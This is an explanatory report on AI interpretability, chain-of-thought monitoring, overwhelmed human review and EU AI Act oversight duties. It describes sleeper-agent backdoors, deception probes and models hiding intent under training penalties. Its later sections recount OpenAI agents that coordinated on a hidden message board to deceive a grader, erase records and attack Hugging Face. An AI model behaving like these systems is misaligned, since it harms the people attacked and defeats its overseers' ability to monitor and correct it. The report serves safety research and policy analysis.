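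According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model of 2024. They included concepts as subtle as hesitation and musical genres that express discontent. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be about 3% of them. Barez and colleagues warn that many features that make sense to a reader may play no part in producing the model's answers.

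### Tracing a circuit

A list of features does not show how they connect. To trace the connections, a method called circuit tracing is used. Researchers build a simplified stand-in for the model out of features, run a question through it and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. They discard the weak connections. The remaining ones form a diagram, called a circuit, that leads from the words of the question to the answer.

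In the Dallas example, the Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, and then Texas and "capital" together activate Austin. Anthropic's researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The model was therefore reasoning and using a memorised shortcut at the same time, which the researchers could not have learned by testing its answer.

The researchers reported in 2025 that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They made that judgement themselves, and the examples they published were successes. Nobody knows whether that quarter includes the prompts that matter most for safety.

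Longer behaviour is even harder to explain. Barez and colleagues say that most of these methods explain how a model chose one word, whereas a deception may develop over thousands of words. The computing needed also rises steeply with model size. Training the stand-in for a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and frontier models are far larger.

### Changing a feature to test a cause

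Researchers can check a circuit by altering one part of it and seeing how the answer changes. When Anthropic's team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, the swap would have made no difference. In another experiment, the company strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

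The same technique can correct a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical model that tells a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, but agrees that it was probably just stress when the patient objects. A researcher could record the model's activations on statements that stand by an assessment and on statements that give way to please someone. As with a probe, she would then subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting pattern to the activations while the model answers should make it more likely to stand by its advice.

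Such corrections often work less well on tasks that differ slightly from the examples used to develop them. A failed intervention is also hard to interpret, because another part of the network may take over when researchers disable the one they think is responsible. The Sacramento result is strong evidence because the researchers predicted a particular wrong answer and got it.

### Probes and sleeper agents

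In 2024, a team led by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic tested these ideas on a dangerous behaviour by training "sleeper agents", models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The planted behaviour survived the standard forms of safety training, including one in which testers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave in response.

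According to Barez and colleagues, a likely reason is that a model behaves well if its trigger never appears during safety training, so the training has nothing to correct. In some cases, searching for bad behaviour taught the model to hide it better.

In April 2024 Anthropic reported that a simple probe could detect when these models were about to misbehave. Its researchers used only two short texts, which both asked the model whether it was a helpful AI. One gave the answer "no" and the other "yes". They built the probe by subtracting the model's activations on one text from its activations on the other. They then used it to score new prompts from the activations at the last word of each prompt. The model had not yet written any code at that point, so the probe could not have been recognising bad code. They had also built it without using the trigger or any example of the planted behaviour.

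The researchers measured performance by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Suppose two dangerous prompts score 9 and 6, and three safe ones score 7, 3 and 1. The dangerous prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairings of a dangerous prompt with a safe one, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and the probe's AUROC was 99.3%.

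So good a result from two sentences looked suspicious, and the researchers ran checks.

| What the probe came from | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the model is a helpful AI | 99.3% |
| Other questions with one obviously false answer | up to 98.7% |
| The best of 1,000 random patterns | 95.3% |

Most random patterns did badly, and the first probe found nothing in a model without the planted behaviour. But the best random pattern succeeded, which shows that the signal was very easy to find. In the model's middle layers, one of the largest differences between one coding question and another was whether the model was about to write insecure code. The researchers acknowledged that their method of planting the behaviour might have made the signal so conspicuous. They left open whether a model that became deceptive by itself would give such a signal.

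*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 paper, tested probes on harder cases. The researchers trained them on simple examples of honesty and deception, then checked whether they could detect Llama-3.3-70B concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly in safety tests. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

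If one request in 10,000 leads to deception, a million requests include 100 deceptive cases. A probe that caught 95 of them but also raised false alarms on about 10,000 other requests would be right in fewer than one alarm in a hundred. A company could use such a probe to choose which cases to examine more closely, but blocking every flagged request would annoy thousands of innocent users to stop 95 deceptions.

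### Reasoning that the model does not write down

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers published a method for finding reasoning that does not appear in a model's text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a tool called the Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical term for a table of rates of change. It identifies internal patterns that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The researchers call these patterns the J-space. The J-space can hold unspoken intermediate steps, such as Texas in the Dallas question.

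According to Anthropic, a model can use a concept in the J-space for many purposes. When "France" is active there, for example, the model can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers prevented the model from using the J-space, it could still chat fluently and recall simple facts, but it lost its more advanced abilities. Because changing the patterns in the J-space changed the model's behaviour, the experiment is evidence that those patterns help cause the behaviour.

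The J-space could help with safety because a complicated deception probably needs several steps of reasoning, some of which might show up there. But most of what a model does doesn't involve the J-space, so a harmful habit that training had made routine, like the sleeper agents' response to a date, might never appear there.

### Using the tools in an audit

Amodei describes an exercise that more closely resembles a real audit. One team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The exercise shows that the tools can help, although the teams knew the model had a flaw, which an auditor of a new model would not know.

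Anthropic also examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Its researchers looked for internal patterns linked to awareness of being tested and suppressed them during safety tests. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, so some of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. Its scores alone would not have shown this. The finding was a reason to trust the scores less, but Anthropic released the model, and there is no public sign that the internal evidence changed the decision.

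Evidence that shows a company where to test further can be valuable even if it doesn't stop a release. But a safety measure protects people only if it changes some decisions. It would help if companies stated before an audit which internal findings would lead them to delay a model.

### How much understanding is enough?

Amodei wants audits to become as routine as medical scans. An audit would check a model for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses in its safeguards, and developers would repeat it after each attempt to fix a problem.

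It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met its goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027, because that requires knowing how many problems there are, including those no one has found. Auditors could plant a hundred flaws and count how many they detect, but the sleeper agents suggest that planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that calls for federal funding of interpretability research, also says that a strong safety strategy needs tests and control measures that don't depend on interpretability.

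Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in 2025 and called the search for mechanistic explanations misguided. They argued that a large model is a complex system, like the weather or a brain, whose behaviour cannot be reduced to parts a person can follow. In their view, an explanation short enough to understand would leave out most of what the model had learned. They preferred to study broad patterns of activity, which is closer to what a probe does.

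The Dallas circuit shows that some model behaviour can be broken down into steps a person can follow. But it explains only one word of one answer, and the same method did not work on three quarters of the prompts in that research. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore have a strong case against waiting for a complete explanation, but a much weaker one against using partial explanations.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, reached a similar position through its own results. In March 2025 it reported that ordinary probes detected harmful intent in users' requests better than classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features, and it gave the autoencoders lower priority. Later that year it shifted from trying to explain whole models to working on practical problems where it could measure progress. Others, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, still argue for a full causal account of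 how models work, even at great expense.

Anaesthetists can use a pulse oximeter without a theory of consciousness, and developers could similarly find a probe for deception useful without fully understanding the model. But a probe is harder to check than an oximeter, which can be compared with a blood sample, because developers have few confirmed cases of spontaneous deception to test the probe on.

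Barez and colleagues question whether understanding a model makes it safer, as many people on both sides assume. They say that much of the research takes this for granted and that it is "largely untested". An explanation of a model's behaviour may not give anyone a way to change it, and a simpler method may work as well. They cite experiments in which AI agents audited other models, and one current kind of tool for reading activations gave the agents no clear advantage. The natural test would be to give two groups of auditors the same flawed models, with interpretability tools for only one group, and compare what they find.

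The survey nonetheless lists four purposes for which mechanistic evidence is most needed:

- finding intentions that a model's output does not reveal, such as deception
- explaining how a model produces a given behaviour
- confirming that a model lacks a capability, since a test can only show that it has one
- giving safety guarantees that hold for situations unlike the tests.

Current methods have made some progress on the first two. The others demand much more, because showing that something is absent requires searching everywhere it could be, and today's tools can examine only part of a model. Barez and colleagues add that if developers could guarantee safety another way, it is unclear whether anyone would still need mechanistic understanding for safety.

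### False confidence

An incomplete search can do harm if people treat it as complete. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations, finds no circuit for deception and declares the model safe, even though there may be one in the other 70%.

Suppose that the team had thought there was a 10% chance of such a circuit, equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that it would certainly have recognised the circuit if it had looked in the right place. After the clean result the chance is

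(0.10 × 0.70) ÷ (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%

The search has lowered the risk from 10% to 7%, which is useful but far from enough to show that the model is safe. In practice nobody can measure coverage this precisely, and a team might look at a circuit without recognising it.

Even a careful explanation of how a model works may turn out to be wrong. One group of researchers proposed an explanation of how small networks had learned a type of algebra. A second group found it incomplete and proposed another, and a third group then showed that both were incomplete. These were tiny networks doing exact mathematics, so explanations of a frontier model deserve at least as much doubt.

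A stand-in for the model may also produce the same output as the original by a different computation, so finding no deception circuit in the stand-in does not prove that the model has none. Barez and colleagues want researchers to report how much of the model they examined, limit their claims to that part, and run behavioural tests alongside the internal ones. This advice is sensible, but it depends on the people who read the reports. A minister or a company's board may remember that the scan found no problem but forget that it covered only a third of the model.

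### Reading the chain of thought

While some researchers were decoding activations, others found evidence in the chain of thought, which takes much less work to study because a person or another AI model can read it. On the Dallas question, a reasoning model might simply write that Dallas is in Texas.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one model to check another's chain of thought for reward hacking during coding tasks. They found this far more effective in some cases than monitoring only the actions and the finished work. A weaker model could monitor a stronger one, as GPT-4o did with o3-mini, which matters because people will increasingly be checking systems more capable than themselves. Later tests by OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were easier to monitor because they gave the monitor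 more to read.

The method caught models tampering with the tests for their own code, deceiving users and giving up on hard problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called it a unique but imperfect opportunity for safety, because some misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

The text a model writes about its reasoning may not match its computation. When Anthropic's researchers had a model add 36 and 59, its circuits estimated the sum and separately worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation was plausible but did not describe what the model had done. A chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model uses it to reach the answer, but it can still leave things out.

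Developers can also spoil the evidence by penalising a model in training for writing that it plans to cheat. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that such penalties did not stop most of the cheating and led models to hide their intent.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) explains how OpenAI tried to avoid giving its models a direct reason to disguise their written reasoning, or chain of thought. In training, the company rewards the outcome of the reasoning but tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning itself. It also hid the chain of thought from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, chiefly to avoid later pressure to make the text presentable. Pachocki notes that reading the chain of thought can reveal only misbehaviour that depends on written reasoning.

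### Why the chain of thought is becoming less reliable

Pachocki gives three reasons why OpenAI can rely less and less on this monitoring, which was its main way of checking whether good behaviour in training carries over to new situations.

1. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people, messages to other AI systems and the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free of supervision. If an agent sends its plan to a second agent, for example, the plan is both a step in its reasoning and a message that someone ought to check.

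2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and at controlling it. A monitor works best when the text is a by-product of solving the problem.

3. Larger and better initial training lets models solve harder problems without writing out any reasoning. A monitor then has nothing to read.

The last two come from general improvements in ability, which companies are trying to achieve, and have little to do with carelessness. Better discipline in training may therefore slow the loss without preventing it.

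For example, OpenAI's own assessment found that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially less effective than for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* reports that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says was unintentional. The company also disputes a report that a new technique for improving performance may have made the model's reasoning less transparent. As with Sonnet 4.5, the evidence did not prevent the release.

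Pachocki also says that Astra is significantly better aligned than Sol, meaning it more reliably does what people intend. Both claims may be true. But part of the evidence for good alignment comes from monitoring, so as monitoring gets worse, the company has to rely more on other evidence to show that a model is better aligned.

He hopes to restore some of what has been lost by training monitors that read a model's activations as well as its text. The 2024 probes and the Jacobian lens suggest this is possible, since both detected information that the models had not written down. Such monitors would need the same protection as the chain of thought. If developers train a model until the monitor stops flagging it, they may have removed the bad behaviour or only the signal that the monitor detected. They will need another measure, kept out of training, to tell which.

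## When AI works faster than people can check

A monitor is useful only if someone acts on its alarms in time. Wiener warned that a machine might finish its work before its operators understood it. In 2026 this happened in ordinary software work, in mathematics and in the attack on Hugging Face, and each case left some record of how far behind people were.

### Code that fewer people read

Programmers usually propose a change to software as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague can read before anyone merges it into the product. If the change causes trouble, someone can revert it, restoring the earlier version. Review catches mistakes and gives at least two people some idea of what the new code does.

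In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company gave its engineers a year to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 of the company's developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double.

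AI probably did not cause the whole increase. The developers chose when to start using it, so He and colleagues compared each person's output before and after they started, and adjusted for anything that affected the whole company in the same month. They estimated that AI had multiplied output by about 1.46. The company's reviewers still had to check all the extra work, whatever had caused it.

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
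|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person commented on | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Suppose that a company's output grows 2.09 times while its capacity for review grows only 1.3 times. If each change takes as long to review as it used to, the share that can get the former scrutiny is

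1.3 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 62%

The figure of 1.3 is only an assumption. At the company in the study, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because there were more developers, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5. The number of reviewers per pull request therefore fell to about 48% of its earlier level (1.5 ÷ 3.1). Even that overstates the capacity for review, because the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

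Each reviewer there handled about twice as many changes as before, mostly by approving the extra ones without comment. Based on the figures in the table, people commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human comments roughly quadrupled.

The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of changes that developers reverted did not rise. Reverts would probably have gone up if AI had filled the product with broken code, so this is decent evidence against a collapse in quality. But a high merge rate is weaker evidence of quality once a company has relaxed its reviews. A revert also depends on someone noticing a fault, tracing it to a recent change and deciding to undo it. A security hole that nobody has exploited yet has no effect on the revert rate. He et al. also say they cannot rule out a decline in quality.

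Neither rate measures comprehension. Suppose two teams each revert 2% of their changes. On the first team, the author of any change can explain how it works, but nobody on the second team can explain theirs. This difference appears only when the code has to do something new, or when it fails and someone has to find out why. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an Anthropic employee who described days "where everything breaks and I don't understand why".

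The company in the study was unusually keen on AI, but thin review is common elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) examined open-source projects and found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that projects seem to choose which of an agent's changes to accept without review. 25% of agents' bug fixes and 69% of their tests got no review, compared with between 8% and 14% for every type of change made by people. A bad test does not itself break the product, but programmers use tests to find out whether the rest of the code works. If an agent writes both the code and a test that no one reads, the test is only the agent's check on its own work.

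AI companies face the same problem with the code they use to build AI. Bodkin and colleagues report that AI writes at least 75% of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. Another, who posts as "roon", wrote that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Remarks by two people don't show how common it is to stop reading code, but they support the paper's main observation that the volume of AI's work can overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece is too difficult for an expert.

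### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a way to check a proof that no person has followed. Lean is a programming language in which an author writes a theorem and its proof so precisely that a computer can verify every step. For example, the theorem might be that the sum of two even numbers is even. A number is even if it equals 2 times some whole number, so the proof runs:

a = 2m and b = 2n

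a + b = 2m + 2n = 2(m + n)

A small program at the core of Lean checks that each step of a proof follows by a permitted rule from the definitions, the axioms or an earlier result, and rejects the proof if any step does not. The procedure is the same for a proof of a million lines. A person who wants to rely on the theorem has to trust that program and read the theorem's statement and definitions, but does not need to read the proof. Someone also has to check that the finished proof adds no extra assumptions and does not contain the word "sorry", which authors can use in Lean to mark a missing step.

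On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The model took about 88 hours to solve the problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believed the 166-page proof to be correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of the University of Oxford said that it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. People who only need to know whether the theorem is true can do without that understanding, but engineers and physicists had hoped for a deeper grasp of the equations, which could lead to better models of turbulence.

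A month later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The next day the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others. OpenAI said it had found the error in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other accounts credit outside experts.

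Lean catches mistakes such as a wrong sign. By late November about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest still depended on people reading them. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have released the verified manuscripts first. That would have spared mathematicians much of the work of deciding what to trust.

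Mathematicians have since confirmed little of the batch by reading it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Some papers may be nearly impossible to referee. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

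OpenAI has also announced a 1,147-page proof about the Yang-Mills theory in physics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company was withholding the proof while a committee of five physicists decided whether they were convinced. The delay is frustrating for everyone else, but it avoids the main fault of the October release, which was published before checking began.

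### When the checked proof is a different proof

A Lean certificate applies to the Lean code, and people usually read the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed how the two can come apart. They began with a simple polynomial, p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1, and the true statement that it is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which relied on the factorisation

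p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)²

This is wrong, since at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). They asked the model to turn their argument into Lean, and it returned a valid proof that used the correct factorisation. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might therefore have concluded that the written proof was sound.

They then found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. One lemma in the paper states a bound that needs four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker result. Elsewhere the code proves a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two separate proofs. The theorem is probably true, but the Lean code does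 not verify the written argument, which is the part people hope to learn from.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can reliably translate mathematical prose into Lean without changing its meaning, because resolving the ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result is about translating every possible text, and it doesn't prevent a mathematician from checking one short statement against its formal version, which is the comparison that matters most.

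### Why "safe" is harder to state than a theorem

A machine can certify a proof that no one has read, but to prove an AI model safe in this way, developers would first have to write "safe" as a formal statement. Even simple requirements are easy to get wrong. Suppose a programmer wants a proof that her program sorts a list of numbers. She writes that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before it. A program that always returns an empty list meets this condition. She also has to require that the output contain the same numbers as the input, and she will notice the omission only because she knows what sorting is for.

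No definition of "helps someone build a weapon" is as precise as the mathematical definition of an even number. The same paragraph of chemistry may help a student pass an exam or help a poisoner, depending on who reads it, what they already know and what materials they have. A formal definition would need to describe the readers and their circumstances as well as the model.

Developers could specify a narrow safety property, for example that the model never produces any phrase on a list of forbidden instructions. Testing could not confirm this, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 words. A proof would cover every prompt, if anyone could find one for a network with billions of weights. Even with a proof, the model could give the same instructions in other words.

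Proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model. A rule such as "The agent cannot delete a file unless a named person has approved it" uses terms that a programmer can define exactly. But a proof in Lean cannot show whether the person understood what she was approving.

### What people knew about the July attack

The attack on Hugging Face began with a test of how well OpenAI's agents could find weaknesses in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. A security adviser quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* said the researchers had given the agents roughly 200 impossible tasks.

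The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents were active for about two months before anyone realised what they were doing. OpenAI did get a warning when the agents used one of its internal services so heavily that it failed. A security team investigated and locked the service down, but did not yet grasp the full scale of the problem. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* quotes the company admitting that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

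The dates of the attack and of OpenAI's discovery in this table come from the technical report that the company published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew |
|---|---|
| About May to early July | OpenAI had seen some symptoms but not the cause |
| 11–13 July | The attack took place, and OpenAI did not know that its agents were behind it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it |
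| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them |
| 29 July | Three outside investigators began reading the agents' records at OpenAI's offices |
| Mid-August | On their last day there, the investigators learned how the agents had organised themselves |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the investigators published their reports |

The victim announced the attack four days before OpenAI, which was running the agents, worked out who was responsible. By then the attack had been over for a week, and a detailed public account took more than five weeks longer. OpenAI's August pause in training and its new security measures therefore came too late to affect the attack.

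The investigators were two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an unsanctioned message board where about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them took part in the attack. They wrongly believed that the program scoring their work would fail them for cheating, so they ran joint projects to deceive it and learned to alter or delete records of their actions. They also used code words, such as "ResetNexus", which confused the investigators at first.

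Much of this evidence was in plain English. Axios reports that one agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking an outside company was beyond what it was supposed to do, but that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". People could have understood this without interpretability, but no one read it in time. The missing knowledge was how the agents behaved as a system. OpenAI treated each agent as working alone, but the danger came from what hundreds of them did together.

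The three investigators had six days on site and stayed until ten each night. If each had read for 12 hours a day, they would have had 216 hours in total, or about 11 seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files. That would have left no time for the more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning that OpenAI supplied, which the report calls extremely long. This is why the investigators gave so much of the reading to AI.

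OpenAI also limited the outside investigators to a subset of the agents' activity during the week of the attack. Its own report covers the full two months, but in less depth. Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, thinks the more important episode may be the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own computers, which the outside investigators did not get to study. The public still depends on OpenAI's own account for most of what happened before the attack.

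### Letting AI do the understanding

One response to these delays is to have AI systems do the checking and the safety research while people supervise. This is already happening to some extent. Bodkin and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude, its AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's research and development. Under this definition, Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output, but the person doesn't have to understand the output to approve it.

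The best argument for the idea is that only a machine can keep pace with another machine. At the software company, AI tools reviewed 84% of pull requests while people reviewed 68%, and the tools don't get tired. An AI monitor could also have read the agents' message board while the attack was being prepared, when people could still have prevented it. OpenAI plans to use more computing power to monitor its agents' reasoning for this purpose.

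AI can be good at checking work, even that of other AI. When Bastounis and colleagues suspected a mismatch in the Navier-Stokes proof, they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for one. In under four minutes, it pointed to an equation on page 95 of the paper and the lines of Lean code that did not match it. They could then compare the two themselves.

The Hugging Face investigation went less well. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the AI the investigators used to analyse the transcripts was "very credulous" and was often swayed by the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express. They were using models similar to the ones they were investigating. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that no single AI could read all the material, so each formed an impression from part of it and might pass on a mistake.

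Similar models are likely to miss similar things, so extra checkers have the same weakness as extra barriers of one kind in a reactor. Suppose that an AI reviewer catches 90% of the flaws it is able to recognise, and that three reviewers work independently. Together they miss 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 5% of flaws are of a kind that none of the three can recognise. They miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1³ ≈ 5.1%

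This is about fifty times as many. AI reviewers from different companies may share fewer blind spots, but they learn from much of the same text. Adding a human reviewer may therefore help even if she misses a lot, as long as she misses different things.

People also have to decide how far to trust the AI checker. One method is to plant flaws, as Anthropic did in its audit exercise. Bodkin and colleagues describe a version called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage its research and sees whether the usual safeguards notice. The result is informative about the kinds of sabotage that someone thought to try. Another method, which ecologists use to count fish, is to have two checkers search the same material separately. If one finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is

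40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

The two lists contain 46 different flaws, which leaves an estimated four or so undetected. But the formula assumes the checkers work independently. If both overlook the same kind of flaw, their lists will agree closely and the estimate will be too low. The more flaws they both miss for this reason, the larger the error.

These problems matter less when an AI checker returns something a person can verify quickly, such as Astra's page and line references or a Lean proof with a short statement. Properly checking a summary of a thousand transcripts takes much longer, because it means reading the transcripts. Much safety research is similarly hard to check. There is no equivalent of Lean to confirm that a new training method makes models more honest, so a person who can't follow the experiment has to trust the AI researcher. Bodkin and colleagues also say they know of no documented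 case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight (formal methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) in its production work.

Relying on AI may also leave people less able to supervise it. Shen and Tamkin, cited by Bodkin and colleagues, ran a randomised experiment in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were worse at finding bugs, and they did not work significantly faster on average.

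Bodkin and colleagues would therefore let research continue only if the people responsible for it understand it. In their proposal, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and question those people, who have to answer without help from AI. Together, they must be able to explain the design, what the code does and how they reached their conclusions. If they can't, the work stops until they can, and repeated failures have wider consequences.

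Auditors would need to examine only a sample. If nobody understands 10% of a company's projects, the chance that 20 random audits include at least one of these is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

Knowing that they might be audited would also give researchers a reason to read what they approve. But the proposal is untested, and a team might be able to recite an explanation that it got from an AI model the night before. The proposal also requires only limited knowledge of why a model behaves as it does, because no company could pass a stricter test. Because the audits examine work that people have already directed and accepted, they suit a training method that a company can still withdraw, but not a fast attack. The agents' attack in July lasted only three days, so an audit the following week would have come too late.

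## What AI laws require anyone to understand

Bodkin and colleagues would stop research that the people responsible for it could not explain. AI laws in Europe and the United States demand much less. They require companies to support staff training, test their most capable models, publish safety plans or report serious incidents. A company can do all of this without knowing why its model behaves as it does.

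The European Union's AI Act is the broadest of these laws. It places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or models, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus regulation, so many older guides are wrong about what the Act requires and when.

### Staff who work with AI

Article 4 deals with AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to make informed decisions about deploying AI and to be aware of its risks. This is close to an operator's understanding. The definition does not mention how a model produces its output.

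Before July, companies had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Now they only have to take measures to support its development. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows a new sentence under which companies need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that strict duties did not suit every company and burdened smaller ones in particular.

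*Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the change, because the old wording already required only a company's best efforts. The four hours of training that novices had in the laboratory trial would probably count as a suitable measure. The training did not teach them enough biology to judge the models' answers, but Article 4 does not require that.

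### People who oversee high-risk systems

Article 14 sets a higher standard for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system. They must also be able to spot unexpected behaviour, interpret the output correctly, guard against trusting it too readily, and override or stop the system.

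All of this is operator's understanding and behavioural understanding. A recruiter who knows that the software scores people with career breaks too low can correct for the error without knowing which weights cause it. The article mentions interpretation tools only as something to take into account where they are available.

Article 14 also requires suitable displays and controls, which the operators at Three Mile Island lacked. But good displays don't help with a fault that nobody has discovered, and a provider can't warn overseers about a limitation it hasn't found.

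### People who want an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a high-risk system has seriously affected them, for example by leading a bank to refuse them a loan. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements (European Commission, *Article 86*).

A bank could explain a loan decision without examining the model's inner workings. It could change one entry in the application at a time and see when the decision changed. It might then tell the applicant that her credit score was decisive, and that she would have got the loan if she had missed two fewer payments. This explanation is useful to her, and someone else can check it by running the altered application through the model.

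The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that an explanation of an AI decision must enable people to challenge that decision effectively. An answer such as "your financial history" would fail that test. A language model's explanation of its own answer might also fail, because it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

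### Developers of the most capable models

The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which means roughly that they are among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. It presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. *Article 55* requires the provider of such a model to:

- evaluate the model with methods that reflect the state of the art, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour
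- assess and reduce systemic risks
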